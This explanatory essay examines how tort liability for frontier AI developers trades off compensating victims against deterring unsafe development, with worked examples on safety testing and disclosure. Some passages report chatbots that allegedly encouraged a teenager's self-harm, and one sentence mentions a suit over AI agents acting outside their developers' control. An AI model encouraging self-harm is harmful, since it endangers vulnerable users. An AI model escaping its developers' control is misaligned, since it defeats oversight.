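# When compensating victims and deterring unsafe AI development conflict

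## What damages are for: paying victims and preventing harm

Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay to someone the defendant has harmed. They are the usual remedy in tort law, under which injured people can sue whoever injured them, even if the two sides had no contract. Damages have two purposes, compensation and deterrence. Compensation is money that makes good a victim's loss, whoever pays it. Deterrence is the effect of an expected cost on how carefully a company carries out a risky activity and how much of it the company does. One payment can serve both purposes, because the million dollars that covers a family's loss also gives the company a reason to avoid causing another.

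A rule that serves one purpose well can still undermine the other. The danger is greatest when the defendant holds most of the knowledge about the risk, as frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta learn how their models misbehave mostly by testing them, and they largely decide how much to test. Some rules that make claims easier to win give a company less reason to test for risks, while some that encourage testing leave injured people without compensation.

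### The terms, in one lawsuit

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a chatbot every night for months, the chatbot comes to encourage self-harm, and the teenager suffers a permanent injury. The parents sue the developer for $1 million. (The case is invented, though the parents of Adam Raine brought a graver one against OpenAI in August 2025, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.)

Under negligence, the developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The parents therefore have to identify something a careful developer would have done, such as testing the model on long conversations about despair, and prove that this developer did not do it. Under strict liability, the developer is liable for harm it caused even if it was careful, so the parents do not have to show that it was careless.

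Under either rule, they must still show that the chatbot caused the injury, and the developer's lawyers will point to the teenager's earlier illness, school and other websites. Causation is even harder to prove in other AI cases. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system.

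Punitive damages are an award above the victim's loss, for reckless or outrageous conduct. If managers knew that the model encouraged self-harm and released it anyway, a jury might add a few million dollars to the parents' one million. The parents would use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, to learn what the managers knew from chat logs, test results and emails about the launch date. A car crash leaves skid marks and witnesses, but after a chatbot injury most of the evidence about whether the developer took care is in its own files. Courts can sometimes infer fault without such evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A months-long conversation rarely contains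 such a clear sign of fault.

### How a payment prevents harm

A company with a 10 percent chance of having to pay $100,000 will pay $10,000 on average, and economists treat that average as a cost like rent or wages. It follows that the company gains from a precaution costing B whenever the precaution lowers its expected damages by more than B. If the precaution cuts the chance of harm from p₀ to p₁, and the damages for each harm are D, the company takes it when

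B < (p₀ − p₁) × D

Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) uses an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100. The first four columns below are Shavell's, and the last three follow from the definitions of the two rules, assuming courts treat moderate care as reasonable care.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Company's total cost, strict liability | Company's total cost, negligence | Expected loss left with victims, negligence |
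|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |

Moderate care might be a filter that detects talk of self-harm and ends the conversation. It costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, so it is worth having. High care, such as the filter plus human reviewers, costs another 3 but reduces expected harm by only 2 more. By this measure, moderate care is best, even though someone still gets hurt one time in ten.

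Under strict liability, the company's total cost is the same as society's, and it chooses moderate care because the total cost of 13 is the lowest in the column. This works because damages equal the harm. If courts awarded only 50, moderate care would cost the company 3 and save it 2.5 in expected damages, so it would take no care. If they awarded 200, moving from moderate to high care would cost 3 and save 4, so the company would take high care even though the extra precaution costs more than the expected harm it prevents. The economic case for using one payment for both purposes is that the sum that exactly repays the victim also leads the company to take the right amount of care.

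Under negligence the company also picks moderate care, because that costs it 3 rather than 15 or 6. But a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the victims bear the 10 of expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that if courts set the standard correctly and companies respond rationally, nobody is ever liable for negligence. The threat of liability then provides all the deterrence, and victims receive no compensation. In practice, some victims do receive damages for negligence because courts and companies make mistakes.

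A court applying strict liability needs to measure only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also determine the best level of care and the actual level. The negligence standard leaves out any precaution that a court cannot observe, so it gives a company no legal reason to take that precaution. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. A developer's search for dangers that nobody has yet described is arguably a similar precaution, at least until discovery turns up documents about it.

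### Care and activity

Besides choosing how careful to be, the company chooses how much of the risky activity to do, such as how many miles to drive or how many people to give a chatbot to. Economists call this its activity level. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two liability rules affect this choice differently.

Suppose a developer takes the moderate care shown in the table and can launch its chatbot in five markets, worth 20, 14, 10, 6 and 2 to it. Each launch costs 3 in care and causes 10 in expected harm. Under strict liability the developer pays for both, 13 a launch, so it enters only the first two markets. Under negligence it owes no damages, because it takes every precaution a court could ask for, so it pays only the 3 for care and enters the first four. The third and fourth launches do more harm than good, turning a net gain to society of 8 into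 a net loss of 2.

Courts could in principle ask whether a careful company would have launched at all, but they seldom do. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) compares the question to a pedestrian's suit against the driver of an SUV, in which the court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for some AI harms, expects courts in AI cases to check for well-established safety techniques but not to question the decision to build a system with those capabilities in the first place. One practical reason, Shavell suggests, is that a court would struggle to calculate the right amount of activity.

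Shavell's 1980 article considers only incentives, so the result leaves out the cost of running courts, who bears risk and who ends up richer. The arithmetic also counts the company's own gain as the whole benefit of the launch. If users gain much more than they pay, a developer that pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit may launch too little. This concern is serious for a general-purpose technology, and it explains much of the disagreement between people who want strict liability for AI and people who fear it.

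### Calabresi's three costs

*The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, helped found the economic study of accident law and gives that law three goals. It should reduce accidents, as long as prevention costs less than the accidents do. It should spread the remaining losses so that they do not ruin the people who suffer them. And it should do both without spending too much on lawyers, courts and claims handlers.

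Economists see compensation as a way to spread losses. A $1 million loss can ruin a family, but divided among ten million chatbot subscribers it comes to ten cents each. A health insurer or a public fund can spread the same loss without anyone establishing who caused it, and usually for less money, because lawsuits are expensive. If paying victims were the only aim, insurance would be better than damages. So the economic case for damages rests mostly on deterrence, and anyone proposing a reform that makes it easier to pay victims has to explain how it would affect the incentive to prevent harm.

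Many people would reject that ranking. They believe that someone who does wrong owes the victim repair, whether or not this prevents future accidents, and that an insurer's payment does not meet that obligation. Shavell acknowledges that this idea matters a good deal to people, especially for accidents, but usually leaves it out of his analysis for convenience.

### Four conditions

One payment does both jobs only under certain conditions. The table's numbers are enough to show what goes wrong without them.

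1. **Victims can trace the harm to the company.** If only half of them can, the company's expected damages with no care are 7.5 instead of 15, and moderate care saves it 2.5 at a cost of 3. It stops taking care, and half the victims get nothing. A court could double the award to those who do win. That would restore the incentive, pay the winners twice their loss and leave the others where they were.
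2. **The company can pay.** If it has only 40 to its name, moderate care cuts its expected payments from 6 to 4, which again is less than the cost. Each victim collects 40 for a loss of 100.
3. **What the company pays depends on its conduct.** Suppose every developer pays a flat 10 a year into a fund that repays all victims in full. Victims do very well out of this. The filter still costs 3 and now saves the developer nothing.
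4. **Proof does not depend on what the company chose to learn.** If the best evidence of carelessness is an internal test report, a company that never ran the test has left the parents little to find.

Each later section drops one of these conditions. The fourth condition gets the most attention because it is the one AI strains in an unusual way.

### Frontier developers and the lawsuits against them

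Safety research is work to find, understand and reduce a model's risks. Developers run evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as write a working computer worm. They also red-team their own models, which means attacking them to see how they fail. They investigate incidents and study the models' internal workings. Outsiders can do some of this on a public model, but they cannot see unreleased versions or private conversation logs. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to know much less than the companies they regulate.

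The February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how much outsiders can depend on what a developer sees. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that, according to one of the families' complaints, OpenAI was first warned eight months before the shooting, when its automated systems flagged the alleged shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and the user opened a second one. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators had recommended telling the police and that its public-relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies this account of its decision. Nobody outside the company could have acted on the warning, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without discovery.

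No general US statute sets out who pays when a frontier model injures someone, so private claims rely mainly on ordinary tort law. New state bills and, in Europe, a new product-liability directive are set to change the liability rules. The number of suits has grown quickly. Axios counted a dozen against OpenAI in August 2026. On September 2, people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed 30 more in federal court, on top of seven that victims' families had brought in April. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). By December 1, one judge in San Francisco's state court was handling a separate group of 33 coordinated suits against the company, mostly over self-harm and mental illness (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*,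 2026).

Governments and campaigners are also suing, mostly for reasons other than compensating particular victims. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight states' main charge as being that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California over incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is, as its title indicates, a request for a court order. If the nonprofits win, the companies will have to change what they do, but no one harmed by an agent will receive money from the case.

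Courts have not settled which liability rule applies to the private suits. US courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that the second requirement is an error. Training frontier models might qualify, since only a handful of firms do it, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. The San Francisco families are instead suing under product liability, which is stricter than negligence in some states. OpenAI argues that product law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service.

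If Calo is right, most of these cases will be about negligence, and so will depend on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen and done. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that defendants are usually not liable for harm they could not foresee, and that developers who have warned about misuse will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen it.

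## Why liability can discourage a developer from testing its own models

A developer that tests a model for dangerous behaviour creates documents such as the testers' prompts, the model's answers, and a memo about what to fix before launch. If the model later injures someone, the injured person's lawyers can demand those documents in discovery. A company deciding whether to run a test therefore has to weigh the risk that the results could be used against it in court.

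### What a test record can prove

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan begins with ordinary market pressure. A company that discovers a danger in its own product risks its reputation and invites scrutiny, so it already has some reason not to look for dangers, and some reason to stop looking once it has found one. Lawsuits strengthen both reasons.

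In the invented case of the injured 16-year-old, suppose that before launch the developer had simulated a thousand long conversations with despairing teenagers, and the model had encouraged self-harm in eight of them. To prove causation, the parents could then show that the model does this to other users too, rather than relying on a single transcript.

The date on the test report also matters because it proves that the developer knew of the danger when it released the model. This makes it hard for the developer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Releasing a model despite a known danger can also look like reckless indifference, which can expose the developer to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan adds that juries in practice tend to award more for pain and suffering when they think the defendant behaved badly.

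The same report can also help the developer by showing that it looked for the problem. If the developer then retrained the model and reduced the eight failures to one, the report is good evidence of reasonable care. Whether the report helps more than it hurts depends on what the developer did next and on how a jury feels about the remaining failure.

Ramakrishnan expects the pressure against testing to be stronger in AI than in older industries, where regulators counteract it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate carmakers and require recalls, and the Environmental Protection Agency can require chemical companies to test their substances. He sees no such regime for AI. This is slightly overstated, since he also cites new laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to adopt protocols against catastrophes such as a large cyberattack by an unsupervised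 model. But those laws don't cover one teenager's conversations with a chatbot.

He does not think AI companies care only about money, but he considers it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. His argument rests on incentives and the history of other industries, and he cites no test that an AI developer dropped for fear of being sued. Frontier developers do test their models, partly because customers want models that work. The argument is strongest for tests that a company could skip without outsiders noticing.

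### Strict liability, negligence and open weights

Strict liability looks like an obvious remedy because the parents would no longer need the developer's internal documents to prove carelessness. The developer would therefore have one less reason to avoid creating those documents. Negligence gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid testing in this respect, because alarming results can supply the fact that plaintiffs have most trouble proving.

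Ramakrishnan thinks this remedy is partial at best. Evidence of bad conduct would still raise punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering under strict liability. A legislature could abolish both, but he considers that a serious sacrifice, because compensatory damages alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

He also thinks strict liability could make the problem worse. When plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness, most of the remaining dispute is about causation. Under negligence, a developer whose records link its model to an injury pays only if it was also careless. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, and it gets no credit for the diligence that produced the records. Creating evidence of causation therefore exposes the developer to more liability.

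Ramakrishnan's example concerns how a developer releases a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A developer can keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests through an interface, which allows it to log what each customer asked for. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machine, and the developer has no logs. If a criminal then uses the published model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital will struggle to show which model the criminal used, even though publishing the weights made the misuse harder to stop.

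Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model through an interface causes $10 million of expected harm, 80 percent of which victims can trace to the developer, and that publishing its weights causes $30 million, 10 percent of which they can trace. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $8 million if it keeps the weights and $3 million if it publishes them, so the more dangerous release is cheaper. Under negligence, if a court would call the first release careful and the second careless, the developer expects to pay nothing if it keeps the weights and $3 million if it publishes them, so the safer release is cheaper.

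It does not favour it by much, though. The threat of a negligence verdict is worth only $3 million because most of the victims still cannot prove whose model it was. If publishing brings the developer $5 million in extra business, it will publish under either rule. (Publishing weights also has benefits for other people, such as outside researchers, which is why Ramakrishnan worries about developers that choose the riskier release "without adequate reason".)

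### Shavell's model of liability and information

An earlier economics paper, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), reached the more reassuring conclusion that strict liability gives people the right incentive to find out how dangerous their own activities are.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, restate and extend the model. A company does not know whether an accident would do a little damage or a lot, but it can find out before it chooses its precautions. If it knows only the average damage, it will take too much care when the activity is fairly safe and too little when it is dangerous. The information is valuable because it corrects both mistakes. Under strict liability the company's total cost matches society's, so the company gains exactly as much from the information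 as society does.

Under negligence, whether companies investigate enough depends on the version of the rule. Shavell considered some versions in which liability depends on both whether the company investigated and how much care it took, and others in which it depends on care alone. In another 1992 paper, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even lead companies to investigate too much, because a company that learns what the law requires and does it escapes liability altogether.

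Insurance can also discourage investigation. A company that has not investigated can buy cover at a price based on the average danger. If it investigates and insurers can see what it found, its premium could rise or fall. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes risk may then prefer not to know, under strict liability as well as negligence. They count the uncertainty about premiums as a loss to society, so in some versions of their model ignorance is the better outcome. In practice, they note, insurers usually renew policies every year and charge more to companies with a bad record of claims, which restores part of the incentive to investigate.

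Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that courts work perfectly. In Shavell's standard account, too, companies under strict liability by definition pay for every loss they cause. In Ramakrishnan's argument, a developer pays only for the losses that are traced to it, and its own tests affect how many are traced. The two arguments do not really contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions about whether victims can trace harm to the company.

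### A test that costs $2 million

An example with invented figures shows how much that assumption matters. A developer can run a $2 million test on a model before releasing it. There is a 1 in 5 chance that the model has a serious flaw, which will do $100 million of harm if left unfixed. If the test finds the flaw, a $10 million fix will cut the harm to $25 million. The developer cannot fix a flaw it has not found.

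Without the test, the expected cost to society is a fifth of $100 million, or $20 million. With the test, the expected cost of the fix and the remaining harm is a fifth of $35 million, or $7 million. Adding $2 million for the test itself brings the total to $9 million, so the test is worth running.

What the developer pays depends on how often victims win. Suppose they win 30 percent of the time, whatever records exist. If the developer does not test, it expects to pay 30 percent of $20 million, or $6 million. If it does test, it expects to pay

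2 + ⅕ × (10 + 0.3 × 25) = $5.5 million

and so it tests, though only just. Now suppose that the test records would raise the victims' chance of winning to 90 percent. Testing then costs the developer

2 + ⅕ × (10 + 0.9 × 25) = $8.5 million

and it is cheaper not to know. But if victims would win 90 percent of the time even without the records, staying ignorant costs $18 million, and the developer tests. All sums in the table are in millions of dollars.

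| Situation | Victims win if untested | Victims win if tested | Developer's cost, untested | Developer's cost, tested | Developer's choice | Expected harm | Harm left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to trace, records make no difference | 30% | 30% | 6 | 5.5 | Test | 5 | 3.5 |
| Hard to trace, records help victims | 30% | 90% | 6 | 8.5 | No test | 20 | 14 |
| Easy to trace | 90% | 90% | 18 | 8.5 | Test | 5 | 0.5 |
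| Every victim wins, as Shavell assumes | 100% | 100% | 20 | 9 | Test | 5 | 0 |

The last two columns show that giving victims access to good evidence can leave them worse off. In this example, the developer responds by not creating the evidence, and victims suffer four times as much harm and four times as much uncompensated harm.

The general condition is easy to work out. Let q be the chance that victims win against a developer that did not test, and r the chance that they win against one that did. The developer pays 20q on average if it does not test. If it does, it pays 4 + 5r: $2 million for the test, a fifth of the $10 million fix, and the victims' share of the $5 million of expected harm that remains. It tests when

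4 + 5r < 20q

When q is 30 percent, the developer does not test if the records would raise the victims' chances of winning above 40 percent. When q is above 45 percent, it tests even if the records guarantee that it will lose. When q is below 20 percent, it does not test, whatever the records would show, because it risks so little by staying ignorant.

Punitive damages can discourage testing even where harm is easy to trace. In the 90 percent case, the developer stands to gain $9.5 million by testing. But the fix leaves $25 million of harm, and the test records prove that the developer knew about it. If juries that saw those records awarded more than about three times the actual loss, but awarded only the actual loss against a developer that never tested, not testing would again be cheaper.

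The example also illustrates Shavell's point about the details of negligence. Suppose that every victim can trace the harm, and that courts consider a developer careless if it releases an untested model and careful if it tests and fixes the flaw. Not testing then costs the developer $20 million and testing costs it $4 million, so it tests. It would pay up to $18 million for a test worth at most $13 million to society, which is the excessive incentive to test that Kaplow and Shavell described. If courts instead ask only whether the developer acted carefully given what it already knew, a developer that knew nothing of the flaw owes no damages, and testing would cost it $4 million without reducing its liability.

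### Which AI harms victims can trace without the company's tests

How much liability discourages testing therefore depends on how strong the victims' case is before they see the developer's files, and this varies a great deal between kinds of AI harm. A family whose child talked to a chatbot for months may have the whole conversation on the child's phone. The transcript connects the model to the child, even if the two sides still dispute what caused the injury. A company that loses money to a hacker who used a published model may have no evidence about the model at all. If the arithmetic above is a fair guide, liability should discourage tests for misuse by strangers more than tests of how a chatbot behaves with its own users.

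A plaintiff who has no test results can also argue that the lack of testing was itself negligent. Weil has raised a difficulty with this argument, which Ramakrishnan takes seriously. The plaintiff has to show that testing would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Since nobody ran the test, nobody knows what it would have found. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, particularly where the usual rule would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. Doing this for untested models would raise q in the example and make it more expensive for developers not to test.

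Lawsuits can also produce information that the company never gathered. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers helped start car recalls by investigating defects themselves. To prove that a car's design was unsafe, they usually had to hire an engineer to examine it. Outside experts can test a public chatbot in a similar way.

### Chemical makers and Meta

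This problem has been documented longest for toxic chemicals. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that the rules on proving causation reward manufacturers for not studying their products. Someone who gets cancer after years of exposure to a solvent has to prove that the solvent can cause that cancer, which takes expensive research. The manufacturer is usually in the best position to do that research but has little reason to pay for it. The legal scholar Margaret Berger concluded the same year that a company could rationally decide against testing its products and disclosing the results.

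Wagner also noted, however, that juries sometimes make companies pay for failing to test. In the cases where juries had awarded damages despite weak evidence of causation, the manufacturer's failure to test had often been bad enough to justify punitive damages as well. She evidently did not think those verdicts had solved the problem. In 2004 she argued that when the stakes are high, companies both resist producing incriminating information and pay to discredit public research on their products, according to an abstract in the Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, was still proposing that liability rules make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know.

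Chemicals are an imperfect guide to AI because cancer can take decades to appear and nothing in the tumour identifies the manufacturer, so victims start with an unusually low q. Social media companies are a closer comparison because their products also work through conversation and attention, and they keep detailed records of their users.

In September 2025, former Meta researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted and altered research on harm to children in its virtual-reality products. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

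The next month, a court ruled on a related dispute in the District of Columbia's case against Meta over teenagers' mental health. Meta wanted to withhold several documents under legal privilege, the rule that keeps lawyer-client communications and litigation preparation out of discovery. Judge Yvonne Williams refused, finding evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit their findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta replied that these were routine lawyer-client discussions and that it had not deleted or destroyed any findings. Bernard and Hendrix note that Meta settled claims by state attorneys general in August 2026. Such a settlement does not establish which side was right about the research.

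If Williams's reading is correct, what happened at Meta is closer to Ramakrishnan's prediction than anything in the AI cases so far, since the lawyers' stated reason was liability. It differs slightly from the worked example because Meta did carry out research, and its lawyers were dealing with what the researchers wrote down. A developer worried about lawsuits could likewise run the test but keep the results vague, which might preserve some of the safety benefit while leaving victims with little evidence.

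### Both sides' use of testing in Raine v. OpenAI

The suit by Adam Raine's parents shows how safety testing can become an issue in an AI case. Ramakrishnan quotes from both sides' pleadings. The parents' complaint, filed in California state court, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by a day. It alleges that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Later suits against OpenAI over suicides and a killing repeat the allegation. One also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that the testing had been cut short.

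OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, relied on the same testing. OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. It also alleged that Raine had a history of mental illness, which bears on causation. Both documents are pleadings, which present each side's account rather than findings about what happened.

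Nothing about the parents' case suggests that OpenAI would be better off if it had not tested its model, which counts against the theory that developers can reduce their liability by not testing. In the passages of the complaint that Ramakrishnan cites, the parents accuse OpenAI of testing too little and do not rely on a test that revealed a danger. A developer that had skipped testing entirely would have been easier to accuse of this. The parents will still need to persuade a jury that a longer evaluation would have changed the model or delayed its release.

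Like OpenAI, other AI developers have cited their precautions in their defence. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. In every case, the company said that it had taken reasonable precautions. A company needs some records to support that argument, though it would prefer records of tests that its model passed.

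### The case that records lower a developer's exposure

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that careful documentation reduces a developer's liability on balance. US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than common practice. The paper cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost and found the owner negligent. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap test could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too. On this view, voluntary standards such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework can carry legal weight without a statute, and a developer that documents how it followed them has solid evidence to show a jury.

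Kierans and colleagues draw their evidence from older industries. They cite a study by Decker and Rauhut, who spoke to judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security and found that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can substantially reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. In aviation, companies have to document flight software in detail throughout its life so that regulators can audit it, which Kierans and colleagues say has helped innovation by making liability more predictable. They contrast this with nuclear governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where researchers described a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

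The comparison is weaker than it looks because aviation companies cannot choose to leave their software undocumented, and when an aircraft crashes there is little doubt about who built it. Victims therefore start with a high q, and the records exist whatever the company would prefer, so it might as well make them good. Kierans and colleagues do not show that a developer would benefit from running a test it was free to skip when victims may never identify the developer. Records of a sound process also differ from records of a flaw, since a jury may be impressed that a developer had a risk committee and still be appalled by a memo telling the committee about the flaw.

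Another proposal would make the developer's private files less important. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts judge human responsibility partly by the AI system's observable features, and treat its safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care. In their account, strong safeguards would help the developer in court and weak ones would help the victim. A developer would then gain less by not testing, because the plaintiffs' expert could examine the safeguards directly, provided the version that caused the harm still exists.

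## Why liability can discourage a developer from reporting what it finds

Suppose the developer in the invented case runs its test, retrains the model and cuts the failure rate from eight in a thousand conversations to one in a thousand. It now has to decide whom to tell. It could warn parents, send the results to a state agency, or give the test to rival developers so they can look for the same flaw, or it could tell no one.

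Liability can encourage reporting as well as discourage it. Under US product law, a company that knows of a danger and does not warn its customers can be liable for that failure, and juries tend to punish concealment when they learn of it. But a published report gives people who had no idea that the chatbot might have contributed to their injury a reason to call a lawyer, while an internal report helps only the victims who sue and get as far as discovery.

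### Polinsky and Shavell's model of disclosure

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examine whether the law should force companies to reveal what they know about their products' risks. In their model, each firm sells a different product and does not at first know how much harm it does, but can pay to find out. Buyers know how risky such products are on average, but not how risky a particular product is or whether the firm has tested it. They believe any result the firm publishes.

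Polinsky and Shavell start with firms that owe nothing for the harm they cause. If disclosure is voluntary, these firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers cannot tell which silent firms are hiding bad results and which never ran a test, so firms can keep withholding. This uncertainty stops the process described in an older economic argument, in which buyers assume the worst of a silent firm, so the safest silent firm discloses its results, then the next safest, until every firm has disclosed.

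Suppose 100 people are considering subscribing to a chatbot that costs nothing to run. Forty of them value it at $10 and the other 60 at $6. Half of such chatbots do each user $2 of harm on average, and the other half do $11. If nobody knows which kind this is, users expect $6.50 of harm, so the 40 who value it most pay $3.50 each, the rest don't subscribe, and the developer earns $140. If users know the chatbot is one of the safer ones, the developer earns the most by charging all 100 of them $4, for a total of $400. If they know it is one of the dangerous ones, nobody subscribes.

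With a duty to disclose, a developer that tests has an even chance of earning $400 or nothing. It earns $200 on average, $60 more than if it didn't test. Without the duty, if half of all developers test, a third of the silent ones are hiding a bad result, and users expect $8 of harm from a silent developer's chatbot. The keen users then pay $2 each, so a silent developer earns $80. A developer that tests earns either $400 or $80, an average of $240, so the test is worth $160 to it. The test is worth more without the duty because a developer can hide a bad result and still earn $80, and because users' suspicion of silence reduces what an untested developer earns from $140 to $80.

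The table assumes that half of the developers can run the test at the price shown and that the test is too expensive for the others. Society's gain is the chatbot's value to its users minus the harm and the cost of testing.

| Price of the test | Rule | Do those developers test? | Society's average gain per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Must disclose | Yes | $190 |
| $40 | May keep quiet | Yes | $180 |
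| $100 | Must disclose | No | $140 |
| $100 | May keep quiet | Yes | $150 |

When the test is cheap, the duty works better because it keeps 40 people away from a chatbot that would do them more harm than good. When the test is expensive, the duty stops the testing, so the 60 casual users never learn which chatbots are safe enough for them. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, but they found no appealing way to characterise when each one is.

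Voluntary disclosure has a fairly small safety advantage in this model because the advantage comes entirely from more good news. Nobody gets a warning about a dangerous product. The model does leave out one benefit of testing. Its firms choose their precautions before they learn the result, so a test never leads to a fix, but a real developer that tests and stays silent may still repair its AI system.

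Negligence changes nothing in these results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts make no mistakes, so no firm is ever liable, and buyers still bear the harm and care about the risk. (The negligence in question is carelessness in making the product, not failure to warn about it.)

Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference. Buyers know that the firm will repay any loss, so they ignore the risk, and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. In the example, a developer that finds its chatbot is dangerous would collect $10 from each keen user and owe $11, so it withdraws the product without publishing anything. The test is worth $140 to society but only $60 to the developer under either disclosure rule, because the developer does not collect all of its users' gains. It therefore won't pay the $100 that the test costs. Polinsky and Shavell expect that developers will usually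 gain less from testing than society does.

However, they add that buyers can often protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with meals to avoid a side effect. If the law denies full damages to people who fail to take sensible precautions, a strictly liable firm wants to publish even bad news, because informed customers get hurt less often. A strictly liable AI developer would therefore have good reason to tell parents which kinds of conversations lead to harm.

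The strict-liability result holds only if every victim is compensated. If many victims cannot trace the harm to the company, it again saves money by staying silent, because publishing what it knows would help more of them do so. The economic model also covers only harm to buyers. A hospital attacked with the help of an AI system may never have been the developer's customer, and the risk of such attacks may barely affect the developer's sales.

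Finally, a duty to disclose works only if the state can find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell think it sometimes can, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If the state could also dictate exactly what firms must test, the duty would have no drawback, but regulators seldom know enough to do this. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

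### Paxil and Avandia

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), accusing it of concealing studies which indicated that its antidepressant Paxil could lead to suicidal behaviour in children. Within days GSK posted the full results of its Paxil trials in children and adolescents, and later that month it announced plans to put trial data on all its medicines online. GSK settled the suit in August for $2.5 million. American Medical News (2004) reported that the company called the accusations "unfounded" and said it wanted to avoid the cost of defending itself.

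The settlement's most important term was a public register. According to CMAJ (2004), the Canadian medical journal, GSK had to maintain it for ten years and include every trial it had sponsored since December 27, 2000, with side effects and trials it had stopped early. Results were due within ten months of a drug first going on sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies* called GSK the first major drug maker to agree to disclose all its studies. The first batch consisted of 65 trials of Avandia, a diabetes drug, and none of Paxil, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*.

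In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic drew on that register for a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 42 trials. They found that patients on Avandia had about 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack than patients in the comparison groups. Most of the trials were too small to reveal this individually. The Corporate Research Project's *GlaxoSmithKline*, a critical profile of the company, says that GSK came to regret the Paxil agreement.

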